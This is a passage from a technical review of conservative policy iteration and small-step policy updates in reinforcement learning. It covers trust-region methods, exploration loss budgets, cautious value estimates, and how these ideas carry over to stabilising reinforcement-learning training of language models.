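2. It updates its estimates of π's action values, with a correction for the fact that β chose the actions.
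3. It changes β to favour actions with higher estimated values.
4. If the estimates have almost stopped changing, or a maximum number of rounds has passed, β becomes the new π. Otherwise π stays the same, and the agent starts another round.

In the two-state example, β would gradually shift towards the new action in both states until it tried the harmful one and earned −10. The agent would then correct its estimate, and β would return to the old action in s₁. Once the values had settled, π could change in a single step to the policy that earns 2. But if β reached the maximum number of rounds without trying the harmful action, π would adopt the mistake.

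Suppose β changes by at most δ(1−γ) in total variation in any state during the last round, and the average value error on the last batch is at most ε. If no single estimate is off by more than 1/(1−γ), the guarantee is

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (1/(1−γ)) × ( Â − ε − 2δ/(1−γ) )

For γ = 0.9, Â = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the return rises by at least 2. In the last round, β may change by no more than 0.001 in any state. A partial update with α = 0.001 and a policy advantage of 0.5 would gain only about 0.005. But a partial update with a positive policy advantage always helps if α is small enough, and this method lacks that safeguard. Under Sandhu and Parr's bound, a value error of 0.5 would remove the whole guarantee in this example, however slowly β changed.

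They first tested the idea in Four Rooms, a grid where the agent starts in the top left room and must reach a goal in the bottom right one. The agent moves as intended 80% of the time and randomly otherwise. They compared the new method with PPO, which discourages large policy changes. PPO overestimated the value of some rarely visited places, and its policy there deteriorated. It then learned to avoid the bottom left room, so it seldom collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Its performance collapsed after about 80 rounds, and it recovered only to a suboptimal policy. The new method, using PPO's update for β, first changed π in round 30. It made 40 changes to π in 195 rounds and reached the optimal policy.

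Larger tests covered 16 Atari games (five training runs each) and 12 simulated control tasks in Brax (12 runs each). One version waited for the values to settle, and the other replaced π at fixed intervals. Scores are percentages of PPO's, and the last two columns compare the average KL divergence of an update with PPO's.

| Test | Median score | Geometric mean score | Tasks better than PPO | Change in π | Change in β |
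|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, settled values | 105.0 | 113.2 | 69% | 1.96× | 0.70× |
| Atari, every 9 rounds | 104.0 | 133.3 | 56% | 6.11× | 0.94× |
| Control, settled values | 100.2 | 103.2 | 50% | 1.08× | 1.05× |
| Control, every 8 rounds | 97.4 | 93.4 | 42% | 14.89× | 1.40× |

On Atari, the version that waited for values to settle was significantly better than PPO in six games and significantly worse in none, at a lenient 10% significance level. Two games, Asterix at 787% and Frostbite at 358%, account for much of the high mean for fixed intervals, and the Frostbite result varied enormously between runs. The typical gain was only about 5%.

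The control results give less support to large steps. The version that waited for settled values still replaced π in about 97% of rounds, so it was almost the same as PPO. With fixed intervals, the steps were much larger but the scores were lower, falling to 73% of PPO's in a walking task. Sandhu and Parr suspect that correcting for the difference between β and π made the estimates too noisy.

The "large" steps are also smaller than they look in the table. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 6.11 times the divergence means roughly 2.5 times the distance. On Atari, π moved that far over nine rounds, during which PPO made nine updates.

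The data-gathering policy, β, remains conservative because PPO's update discourages large changes to it in each round. Sandhu and Parr conclude that small updates are useful mainly for exploring safely. Their theorem compares the new π with the old one, but the agent follows β between those updates, and the theorem does not rule out a fall in β's return. A robot collecting data could therefore drive into a wall even while π is fixed. Where data gathering is dangerous, the method still needs small steps or some other protection for β.

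Sandhu and Parr suggest gathering the data in a learned model of the environment instead. Wendl and colleagues already have their agent explore in such a model. They point out that an agent may miss the best policy if it searches only among those it knows to be safe, so theirs also explores to expand the set of policies it knows to be safe.

### A loss budget for exploration

Huang and colleagues propose letting expected return fall by at most a fixed amount from one deployment to the next so that the agent can explore. They consider settings such as recommendation systems, where replacing a policy is difficult but running it many times is easy. Before each deployment, the agent uses all its data to compute a cautious policy, based on pessimistic estimates, and an exploratory policy, which seeks out what the agent does not yet know. Each episode uses the exploratory policy with probability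 α and the cautious one otherwise.

Suppose returns are between 0 and 10, the cautious policy and the previous deployment both earn 6, and the budget is 0.1. In the worst case the exploratory policy earns nothing, so the mixture loses 6α and α can be at most 1/60. If the agent needs 1,000 exploratory episodes, the deployment must last about 60,000 episodes.

The total loss in this worst case is 6,000, the same as for 1,000 exploratory episodes in a row. With a budget of 0.01, the deployment would take 600,000 episodes and still lose 6,000. A smaller α spreads the loss from exploration over more episodes or more users but does not reduce the total.

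Choosing one policy for a whole episode is a far more efficient way to reach hard-to-reach states than mixing the policies action by action. At α = 1/60, an exploratory policy that needs five particular actions in a row completes them in one episode out of 60 on average. If the cautious policy never takes those actions, an action-level mixture completes them in only one episode out of 778 million.

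The budget needs to be measured from the same reference return for every deployment. If each deployment's return were instead allowed to be 0.1 lower than the previous one's, the return could fall by 2 over 20 deployments.

A designer also cannot always save time by doing all the exploration in one very large deployment. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of deployments must grow almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, unless the batches become exponentially large. In their example of a medical treatment with several stages, patients may drop out if the first stage does not work, so the agent learns little about the later stages.

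### When a small step protects and when it delays

A small α is most useful when many episodes pass before the agent can react. Suppose a fleet of robots runs 100 episodes a day and sends back its data at night. In the two-state example, a full update would make all 100 episodes on the first day harmful. With α = 1/24, there is an 84% chance that none of them are harmful. If a harmful episode does occur, the agent can correct its estimate that night.

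Over a long period, the same mixture only postpones the harm. In 10,000 episodes, the fleet would almost certainly take the harmful action at least once, and would take it about 17 times if nobody corrected the estimate. A small α is likely to avoid the harm only if the number of episodes is well below 1/α². If even one occurrence is unacceptable, somebody must use the delay to look for the danger without waiting for an accident to reveal it, for example in a simulator or by inspecting what the target policy would do in s₁.

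Researchers also disagree about how much risk to allow early in training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, loosen the cost limit at first and tighten it later, because strict limits make early exploration inefficient. To reduce violations during training, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) instead proposes starting with a very strict limit and gradually relaxing it. Early violations do no damage in a simulator, so the first schedule makes sense there if it leads to a better final policy. The second is easier to justify on a real machine.

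Small steps can also prolong a danger the agent already knows about. Suppose the current policy causes one collision a day through a single bad choice, and the agent has found a target that avoids it. A full update ends the collisions at once. With one update a day at α = 0.01, the old choice still has a share of 0.99 after the first update, 0.9801 after the second, and so on. Over time, this adds up to 99 further collisions.

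## Partial updates in neural networks and language models

Conservative policy iteration produces a mixture of all the target policies the agent has adopted. If every policy is a table, the agent can average the entries and keep a single table. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not give a mixture, so the agent would have to store the networks separately. At a constant α of 0.01, the latest 460 networks make up 99% of the mixture, and at α = 0.001 the latest 4,600 or so do. The agent can choose an action by running one network at random, but it needs all of them to calculate the mixture's action probabilities.

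The agent can instead train one network to imitate the mixture and discard the other networks. This adds a copying error, which does not shrink with α. An error of 0.02 in total variation is a tenth of the largest change the update can make at α = 0.2, but 20 times the largest change at α = 0.001. The very small steps that the theory recommends are therefore the hardest to carry out with networks.

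### Deep conservative policy iteration

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020) tried the copying approach in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method at the time, which trains a network to estimate action values and acts greedily on the estimates. They added a policy network and trained the two together.

1. The value network learns to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under an older copy of the policy.
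2. The policy network learns to imitate a mixture of its older copy, with weight 1−α, and the greedy policy for the current value estimates, with weight α.
3. At regular intervals, the current networks replace the older copies.

The training data come from many earlier policies, and the values are only partly up to date when the policy changes. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that the original guarantee no longer holds.

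They tested constant values of α and several adaptive ones, including

α = α₀ × (average advantage of the greedy policy) / (largest action value)

Both quantities are running estimates, and the designer chooses α₀ by experiment. When written with plain discounted sums, the original formula multiplies the same ratio by (1−γ)/(4γ), which is about 0.0025 for γ = 0.99. The best-known setting in the experiments, α₀ = 0.1, is about 40 times as large.

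That setting did well on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Over 50 runs, the agent settled at an average score of 480 with a standard deviation of about 20. DQN settled at about 300 with a standard deviation of about 200, although it was poorly tuned for this task. With a constant α of 0.001, learning was very stable but slow, and larger constants made it faster but less stable. Even α = 1 was slightly more stable than DQN, so some of the benefit came from the copying, which smooths the greedy policy.

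The method also beat DQN on 15 of 20 Atari games and more than doubled DQN's score on some of them, but learning was not noticeably more stable. The agent played almost greedily on the value network's estimates, rather than acting on the mixture, because this gave better scores. The mixture affected only the values that the network learned, so the Atari results provide little evidence about whether partial updates protect an agent while it acts.

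### Cautious actor-critic

An actor-critic method trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic. *Cautious Actor-Critic* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) brought mixing to such methods for robots whose actions are continuous, such as the force at each joint. The agent cannot compare every continuous action to find the greedy one, so the method uses a softer target policy that favours actions with high estimated values but stays close to the current policy.

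The mixing constant α is the target's average advantage divided by a stand-in for the spread of its advantage across states, clipped to between 0 and 1. This resembles the formula in *Safe Policy Iteration*, but without the policy distance or the factor that depends on γ. Zhu and colleagues dropped that factor because it goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In the published rule, the stand-in is a slower moving average of the same advantage estimates, so α falls when the latest advantages are low compared with recent ones, and it is zero when the latest estimate is negative.

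The tests used five simulated robots. The table gives the largest fall in return from one evaluation to the next. "Full updates" is the same method with α = 1, SAC is a widely used actor-critic method, and a dash means the method learned nothing useful.

| Task | PPO | SAC | Full updates | Cautious actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,979 | 7,793 | 7,160 | 1,811 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 3,717 | 4,200 | 1,870 |
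| Hopper | 1,598 | 2,598 | 2,944 | 1,944 |
| Humanoid | – | 4,115 | 3,092 | 2,199 |
| Walker2d | 1,673 | 4,577 | 4,310 | 1,345 |

Mixing reduced the largest fall by 29% to 75% compared with full updates, but learning was slightly slower. It reached returns comparable to those of the other methods. However, it still had falls of well over 1,000, so improvement was far from monotonic, and PPO's largest fall on Hopper was smaller.

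Performance depended heavily on the choice of α. When Zhu and colleagues removed the rule that sets α to zero after a negative estimate, the agent learned faster but its return fluctuated widely. The formula that had worked on Atari made α so small that the agent learned nothing useful. More recent work in this line has moved away from mixing. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), for example, limits policy changes with a KL penalty.

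### From mixtures to trust regions

The most widely used descendants of conservative policy iteration are trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 and 2017. Both change the parameters of a single network instead of mixing policies, and they limit how far the network's action probabilities can move.

The step from mixing to a limit starts with a more general form of the original bound. Let L be the new policy's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, divided by 1−γ. For any new policy,

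J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ L − (2γξ/(1−γ)²) D_max²

where ξ is the largest absolute advantage of any action and D_max is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. For a mixture, L is α𝔸/(1−γ) and D_max is at most α, which gives the familiar gain proportional to α and penalty proportional to α². But the bound doesn't require a mixture. It holds for any policy that is equally close to the current one, so the agent can search for the best policy nearby instead of choosing a target and moving part of the way.

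Pinsker's inequality then replaces D_max² with half the largest KL divergence, which is easier to work with. The agent could maximise L minus the resulting penalty, but the penalty is so large that the steps would be tiny. TRPO instead maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the average KL divergence over the visited states. Constrained policy optimization later added a cost limit to this method.

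A KL limit of 0.01 allows an average total variation of up to √(0.01/2), or about 0.07. A mixture with α = 0.07 would keep total variation within that limit in every state. The KL limit applies only to the average, so if the policy changed only in states that account for 1% of visits, the KL divergence there could be 1, which allows a total variation of up to 0.71.

TRPO is expensive for large networks because it has to estimate how sensitive the policy is to combinations of parameters. PPO avoids this by looking at the probability ratio of each action the agent took:

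r = π_new(a|s) / π(a|s)

The agent maximises the average of min( rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ), where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" limits r to the given range. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability once r reaches 1.2, and stops rewarding a decrease in a bad action's probability once r reaches 0.8. If r moves the wrong way, the clipping does not apply, so the agent can still correct the mistake.

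In each state, the total variation distance equals half the average of |r − 1|. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, this distance would be at most 0.1. But PPO only removes the reward for moving a ratio further outside the range. Ratios can still leave it, because an update that changes the network's output in one state also changes its output in others.

Clipping also treats rare actions differently from mixing. With α = 0.2, the delivery robot raised the courtyard's probability from 0.10 to 0.28, a ratio of 2.8. PPO with ε = 0.2 would remove the incentive to raise it beyond 0.12. For actions that become less likely, the two rules have the same threshold, since the mixture also keeps at least 80% of their old probability.

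### Steps larger than the theory allows

The original formula without γ in the denominator, α = (1−γ)²𝔸/4, never gives more than (1−γ)/4, because 𝔸 is at most 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.0025. Sandhu and Parr likewise say that the policy must change by less than 0.25% in any state to guarantee improvement.

Common methods take much larger steps. Sandhu and Parr cite measurements from 2020 in which TRPO and PPO had an average KL divergence of about 0.05, which they describe as at least 20 times too large. The factor of 20 appears to come from dividing a KL divergence of 0.05 directly by a total variation of 0.0025. These are different measures, and Pinsker's inequality is needed to put them on the same scale.

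| Method | Reported change | Total variation | Multiple of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit of 0.01 | average KL 0.01 | up to 0.07 | up to 28 |
| TRPO and PPO as measured | average KL about 0.05 | up to 0.16 | up to 63 |
| Muesli, a method from 2021 | total variation up to 0.46 | up to 0.46 | up to 184 |

Even this comparison favors the first two rows, because their distances are averages over states, while the limit of 0.0025 applies to every state.

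One explanation for why these methods work as well as they do is that the bounds assume the worst case for every departure from the old path, while in most tasks such departures do less harm. In the earlier comparison of step-size formulas, just using the actual policy distance and advantage spread allowed a step 80 times larger.

Sandhu and Parr offer a different explanation. Their bound depends on how accurate the value estimates are in the states that the next policy visits. If a network generalises well to those states, a large step is safe, and a tiny one wastes data and computation. To justify larger steps, a designer would need better estimates of how much a changed policy can lose if the first explanation is right, and tests of the value estimates in new states if Sandhu and Parr are right.

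Neither fully accounts for the failures. PPO's return collapsed in Sandhu and Parr's Four Rooms test, and the falls of 1,600 to 2,000 in the robot tasks also occurred with PPO's usual limits on policy change.

### Value estimates that stay below the truth

An agent can also be cautious about the values themselves. Reliable policy iteration, by Eshwar and colleagues, keeps all its estimates at or below the true values. Its conservative version, conservative reliable policy iteration (CRPI), adds a partial update. If f_k is the previous estimate, the agent looks for the function f that is furthest from f_k and satisfies, for every state and action,

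f_k(s,a) ≤ f(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) + γ × (average of f one step later under the current policy)

Applying the right-hand inequality repeatedly replaces more of the estimate with actual rewards each time, so f cannot exceed the true value. The left-hand inequality ensures that estimates never fall.

The first estimate must also satisfy the right-hand inequality, which the agent can ensure by subtracting a constant from every estimate. Suppose γ = 0.9 and some estimate is 0.5 too high. Lowering all estimates by 5 lowers the left side by 5 but the right side by only 4.5, which removes the excess.

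The agent then mixes in the greedy policy for f. Leaving out a correction for the fitting error, the mixing constant is

α = (1−γ)𝔸_f/(γ D S_f)

This is the formula from *Safe Policy Iteration* with the policy advantage and its spread calculated from f instead of the true values. The correction uses the gap between the two sides of the right-hand inequality, and the agent uses the corrected α when it is positive. With exact values, the gap is zero and the two formulas are the same.

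CRPI guarantees each new policy a minimum return, which never falls because the estimates never fall. It does not guarantee that the new policy improves on the old one.

Eshwar and colleagues also prove that, for a related choice of α, the shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates, until it reaches a limit set by the fitting error. They assume that every policy makes at least a minimum share of its visits to each state and action that an optimal policy uses. With γ = 0.9, a minimum share of 0.1 and fitting errors of at most 0.01, the limit is about 170. No return can exceed 10 here, so the result shows how errors affect learning but gives no useful guarantee about the final policy.

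In the experiments, full updates with cautious value estimates did better on average than partial updates. In the inventory task, a shop with room for 49 items decides how many to order each day. An item costs 5 and sells for 10, each unsold item costs 1 to store, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 49. The value function had 75 parameters for 2,500 combinations of stock and order. Over 100 runs, reliable policy iteration with full updates learned fastest and reached the best average return. CRPI was competitive, but its results varied more, and some of its runs ended higher. Conservative policy iteration and safe policy iteration often had more accurate value estimates but worse policies.

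The chain walk had 50 states and 90 adjustable parameters for 100 state-action pairs. Full updates again had the best average over 25 runs, with CRPI close behind. Because results depended heavily on the random features of the value function, Eshwar and colleagues tried ten sets of features for each method and reported the best. This makes all the methods look more reliable than they would be with one arbitrary set.

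They also tested the idea on simulated robots by adding it to DDPG, an actor-critic method. This version does not mix policies, so its results are evidence for cautious values and not for partial updates. The final returns below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with cautious values |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
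| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

Only Walker2d shows a large difference relative to the variation between runs in both methods. The network version also replaces the strict inequality with a penalty, which it adjusts until the inequality holds about 75% of the time, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Even where the guarantee holds, the method can get stuck if no higher value estimate satisfies both inequalities.

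### Bounds for long responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt and the response so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1 and the earlier bounds become infinite.

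Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a version for this setting in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For a response of at most T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1,

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ L − 2T(T−1) D_max²

Here L is the improvement predicted by changing one token at a time, and the penalty covers the combined effect of several changes. The penalty grows with the square of the sequence length because an early change affects all later tokens.

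Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* how quickly this becomes useless. With 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the penalty can be as high as 1,677, while the reward can be at most 1. An action-level mixture with α = 0.001 helps explain why, since the old model would choose all 4,096 tokens in only 1.7% of responses.

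Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that also use the difference between the two models' distributions of whole responses. In their example, the total variation is at most 0.005 for any token and 0.05 for whole responses. Their best bound reduces the penalty to 4.1. This still rules out any guaranteed improvement when rewards are at most 1, although they call the guarantee "non-vacuous".

A simpler calculation is more useful here. If the distributions of whole responses differ by 0.05 in total variation, the expected reward cannot fall by more than 0.05, whatever the reward measures. This limits the loss but doesn't guarantee improvement. Keeping the total difference that small over thousands of tokens is difficult.

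Early tokens influence more of the response than later ones, so an update should arguably change their probabilities less. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPPO, a method that limits changes more strictly near the start of the response and also limits the total change up to each point.

### Clipping individual tokens

PPO and its variants are standard for training language models. One popular variant, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value network. The clipping works as before, but a language model samples from a very large number of tokens, most of them extremely unlikely.

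Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping limits the wrong changes in language models. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and PPO clips the update, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows it, although 19% of the total probability has moved. A mixture with α = 0.01 would permit the first change and rule out the second.

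Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) instead compares probabilities by their difference. Its simplest form blocks an update if the sampled token's probability has already changed by more than a threshold and the update would push it further. This check ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed among other tokens. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, so the simpler check seems to be enough.

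In a stability test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, even though learning rates in this field are often as low as one millionth. DPPO reached almost perfect scores.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that followed a below-average response and had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold, yet they were the main cause of the collapse.

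This suggests another reason why methods with oversized steps often remain stable. Most large changes may be harmless as long as the method blocks a few very damaging ones. An average KL limit can miss those damaging changes, since a handful of extreme changes barely affects the average. However, the experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, and a threshold of 0.5 is far too loose for any of the bounds.

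In larger tests, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five configurations with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Relaxing the limits on rare tokens also sped up learning, which fits the earlier point that small steps slow exploration. When only the limit on making rare tokens rarer was relaxed, learning was fast at first, but the model's output then lost its variety and performance fell.

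### When sampling and training systems disagree

In the theory, α = 0 leaves the policy the same as the one that collected the data. This does not hold for large language models, because one software system generates the responses quickly and another calculates the updates. The two systems round numbers differently, so the same parameters can give different probabilities. A smaller step does not remove this difference.

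The effect can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one system and about 0.001 in the other. The systems also differ when delays leave the sampling system using older parameters.

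Qi and colleagues found that DPPO stayed stable when its trust region limited changes from the sampling system's probabilities. Many programs instead recalculate the old probabilities with the training system and limit changes from those. When DPPO did this, the mismatch between the two systems' probabilities grew and performance collapsed. Using the sampling system's probabilities also avoids the recalculation, which they estimate takes about 25% of training compute.

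Li and colleagues go further and discard a whole response if the two systems disagree too much on any of its tokens. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, PPO-style clipping made training less stable than no clipping. Training stayed stable when they discarded responses with a KL divergence above 0.05 at any token, or when they discarded those with an average above 0.001. When these limits were doubled, training stayed stable only if both were applied together.

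These limits are much looser than the theory requires, since 0.05 is 500 times the value in the example with the penalty of 1,677. Discarding responses also does not bring the two policies closer. The guarantee needs the limit to hold in every situation the model could reach, and if it did, no responses would be discarded. The method also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the method discards 5% of responses with 500 tokens but 34% of those with 4,096.

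Li and colleagues conclude that checks on single tokens cannot guarantee control of the error. DPPO was stable in practice with such checks, which is compatible with their conclusion because training can be stable without a guarantee.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the instability. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a system in which the training and inference probabilities agree exactly, and concludes that the mismatch alone is a significant trigger of collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead describes the mismatch as a symptom of noisy optimisation that gets worse as the model changes. It proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer, which stabilised training at several model sizes. If this view is right, smaller steps help after all, because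 they keep the model away from regions where rounding differences have large effects.

Researchers similarly disagree about correcting for the mismatch. A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two systems' probabilities and caps large ratios. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the cap made training collapse earlier, probably because it mostly affects rare tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cap that is looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones. This cap gave the best average score over five benchmarks on three mixture-of-experts models, so the form of the cap may matter more than whether one is used.

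### Interpolating weights and anchors

Averaging the parameters, or weights, of an old and a new language model takes little compute and produces a single model, but that model is not a mixture of the two policies.

An early use of partial updates in language models was to preserve abilities that a model tends to lose when it learns from human feedback. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares a KL penalty for moving away from the original model with averaging the weights from before and after this training. Averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than any of the three penalty strengths tested.

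*Forget About It* (2025) interpolates weights while training a model on a series of tasks, using supervised examples instead of rewards. It periodically moves the weights partway back towards a checkpoint from an earlier task, then continues training. This often preserved old skills about as well as the tested methods that retrain on old data. However, moving the weights back also makes the new task harder to learn, which is the same trade-off that α controls in a mixture.

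Zhang and Ba (2026) use averaged weights in another way in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Training usually includes a KL penalty that ties the model to an anchor, normally the model from before training. They replace this fixed anchor with a moving average of the weights:

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1−η) × current model

The anchor follows the model slowly, so the penalty discourages sudden changes but allows large ones over time. Because the averaged model never generates the responses, this method is related to trust-region methods and is not a partial update of the acting policy.

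Zhang and Ba's analysis shows that a stronger pull toward the anchor is not always more stable. Let c be the product of the learning rate, the strength of the penalty and the model's greatest sensitivity to a change in its weights. If c is below η, the distance between model and anchor settles smoothly. If c is between η and 1+η, each correction overshoots and the distance oscillates before settling. If c is above 1+η, the oscillations grow. The result assumes small changes and a nearly constant gradient.

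The moving anchor, combined with a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine rose from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark and from 27.4% to 40.5% on another. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the anchor from that of the new estimate.

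*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) presents DAR, a method that penalizes divergence from a point between the original and the current model. On three datasets, DAR achieved higher reward for a given KL divergence than methods with a fixed anchor. But the comparison measures DAR's divergence from an anchor that moves with the model, which makes a low figure easier to achieve.

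### Stability, forgetting and harmful behaviour

The experiments on clipping and mismatch measured stability and reward, mostly on mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues also trained two models on open-ended alignment data, and DPPO earned higher reward-model scores than GRPO. The reward model is a network that estimates how good an answer is, so a higher score does not show that the answers were less harmful.

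The work on interpolation is mainly about forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets. This appears to support a KL penalty, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared methods and found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training because the model learns from its own responses, not because of the penalty. Both findings can be true if learning from its own responses already keeps the model close to the original.

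Forgetting matters for safety when further training might erase a model's learned refusals of dangerous requests. Keeping the model close to the original helps preserve these refusals, but it also preserves any harmful answers the original already gives.

A limit on the average KL divergence also gives little protection against harm on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a request for help with something dangerous, and training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 99%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 4.5 on those prompts but 0.00045 on average. A developer would have to test the dangerous prompts separately to detect the change, or limit the KL divergence on each of them to prevent it.
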